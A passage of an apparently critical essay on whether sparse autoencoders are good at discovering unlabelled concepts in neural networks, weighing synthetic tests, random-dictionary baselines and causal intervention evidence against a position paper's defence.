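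This is a convincing answer to Kantamneni's and Wu's results. Losing to a method that needs a labelled concept is weak evidence of how well autoencoders propose concepts that nobody has labelled. *Position* also doesn't overclaim, since it acknowledges that autoencoders may become competitive on known concepts and that some people will consider those tasks more important.

The synthetic tests, by contrast, did test discovery, because the autoencoders in Korznikov's experiment received only activations, with no list or labels. When the concepts varied in frequency, three of the four types of autoencoder missed more than 90% of them. The missed concepts were mostly rare ones, which an analyst is also less likely to have thought of. *Position* doesn't discuss this kind of evidence. Its defence still works for someone who needs a few good hypotheses, but it is much weaker for an auditor who wants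 to conclude that a concept is absent because no entry represents it.

The random baselines affect the argument less directly. *Position* could set aside the results on probing and editing, since both start from known concepts. It can't set aside the results on interpretability, because people usually discover a concept by reading an entry's description, and a description can be accurate even if the network never learned the concept.

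How much this matters depends on whether the aim is to learn about the data or about the network. A researcher studying what makes people click on headlines can get the hypothesis "protests" from either a trained or a random dictionary, provided that it holds up on new headlines. But labelling more text can't show whether a network uses a concept. For that, the researcher has to change the concept inside the network and observe the output, as Lindsey's group did with the rhyme.

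A direct test of the argument would give trained and frozen autoencoders the same discovery task. Korznikov's group didn't include one among their four measures. *Position* reports that HypotheSAEs did better than selecting features directly from the text vectors, which shows that the dictionary helps. But a frozen autoencoder also provides thousands of sparse candidates. If it led to equally good hypotheses, the results would be due to the long list of candidates and the checking that follows, not to the concepts found in training.
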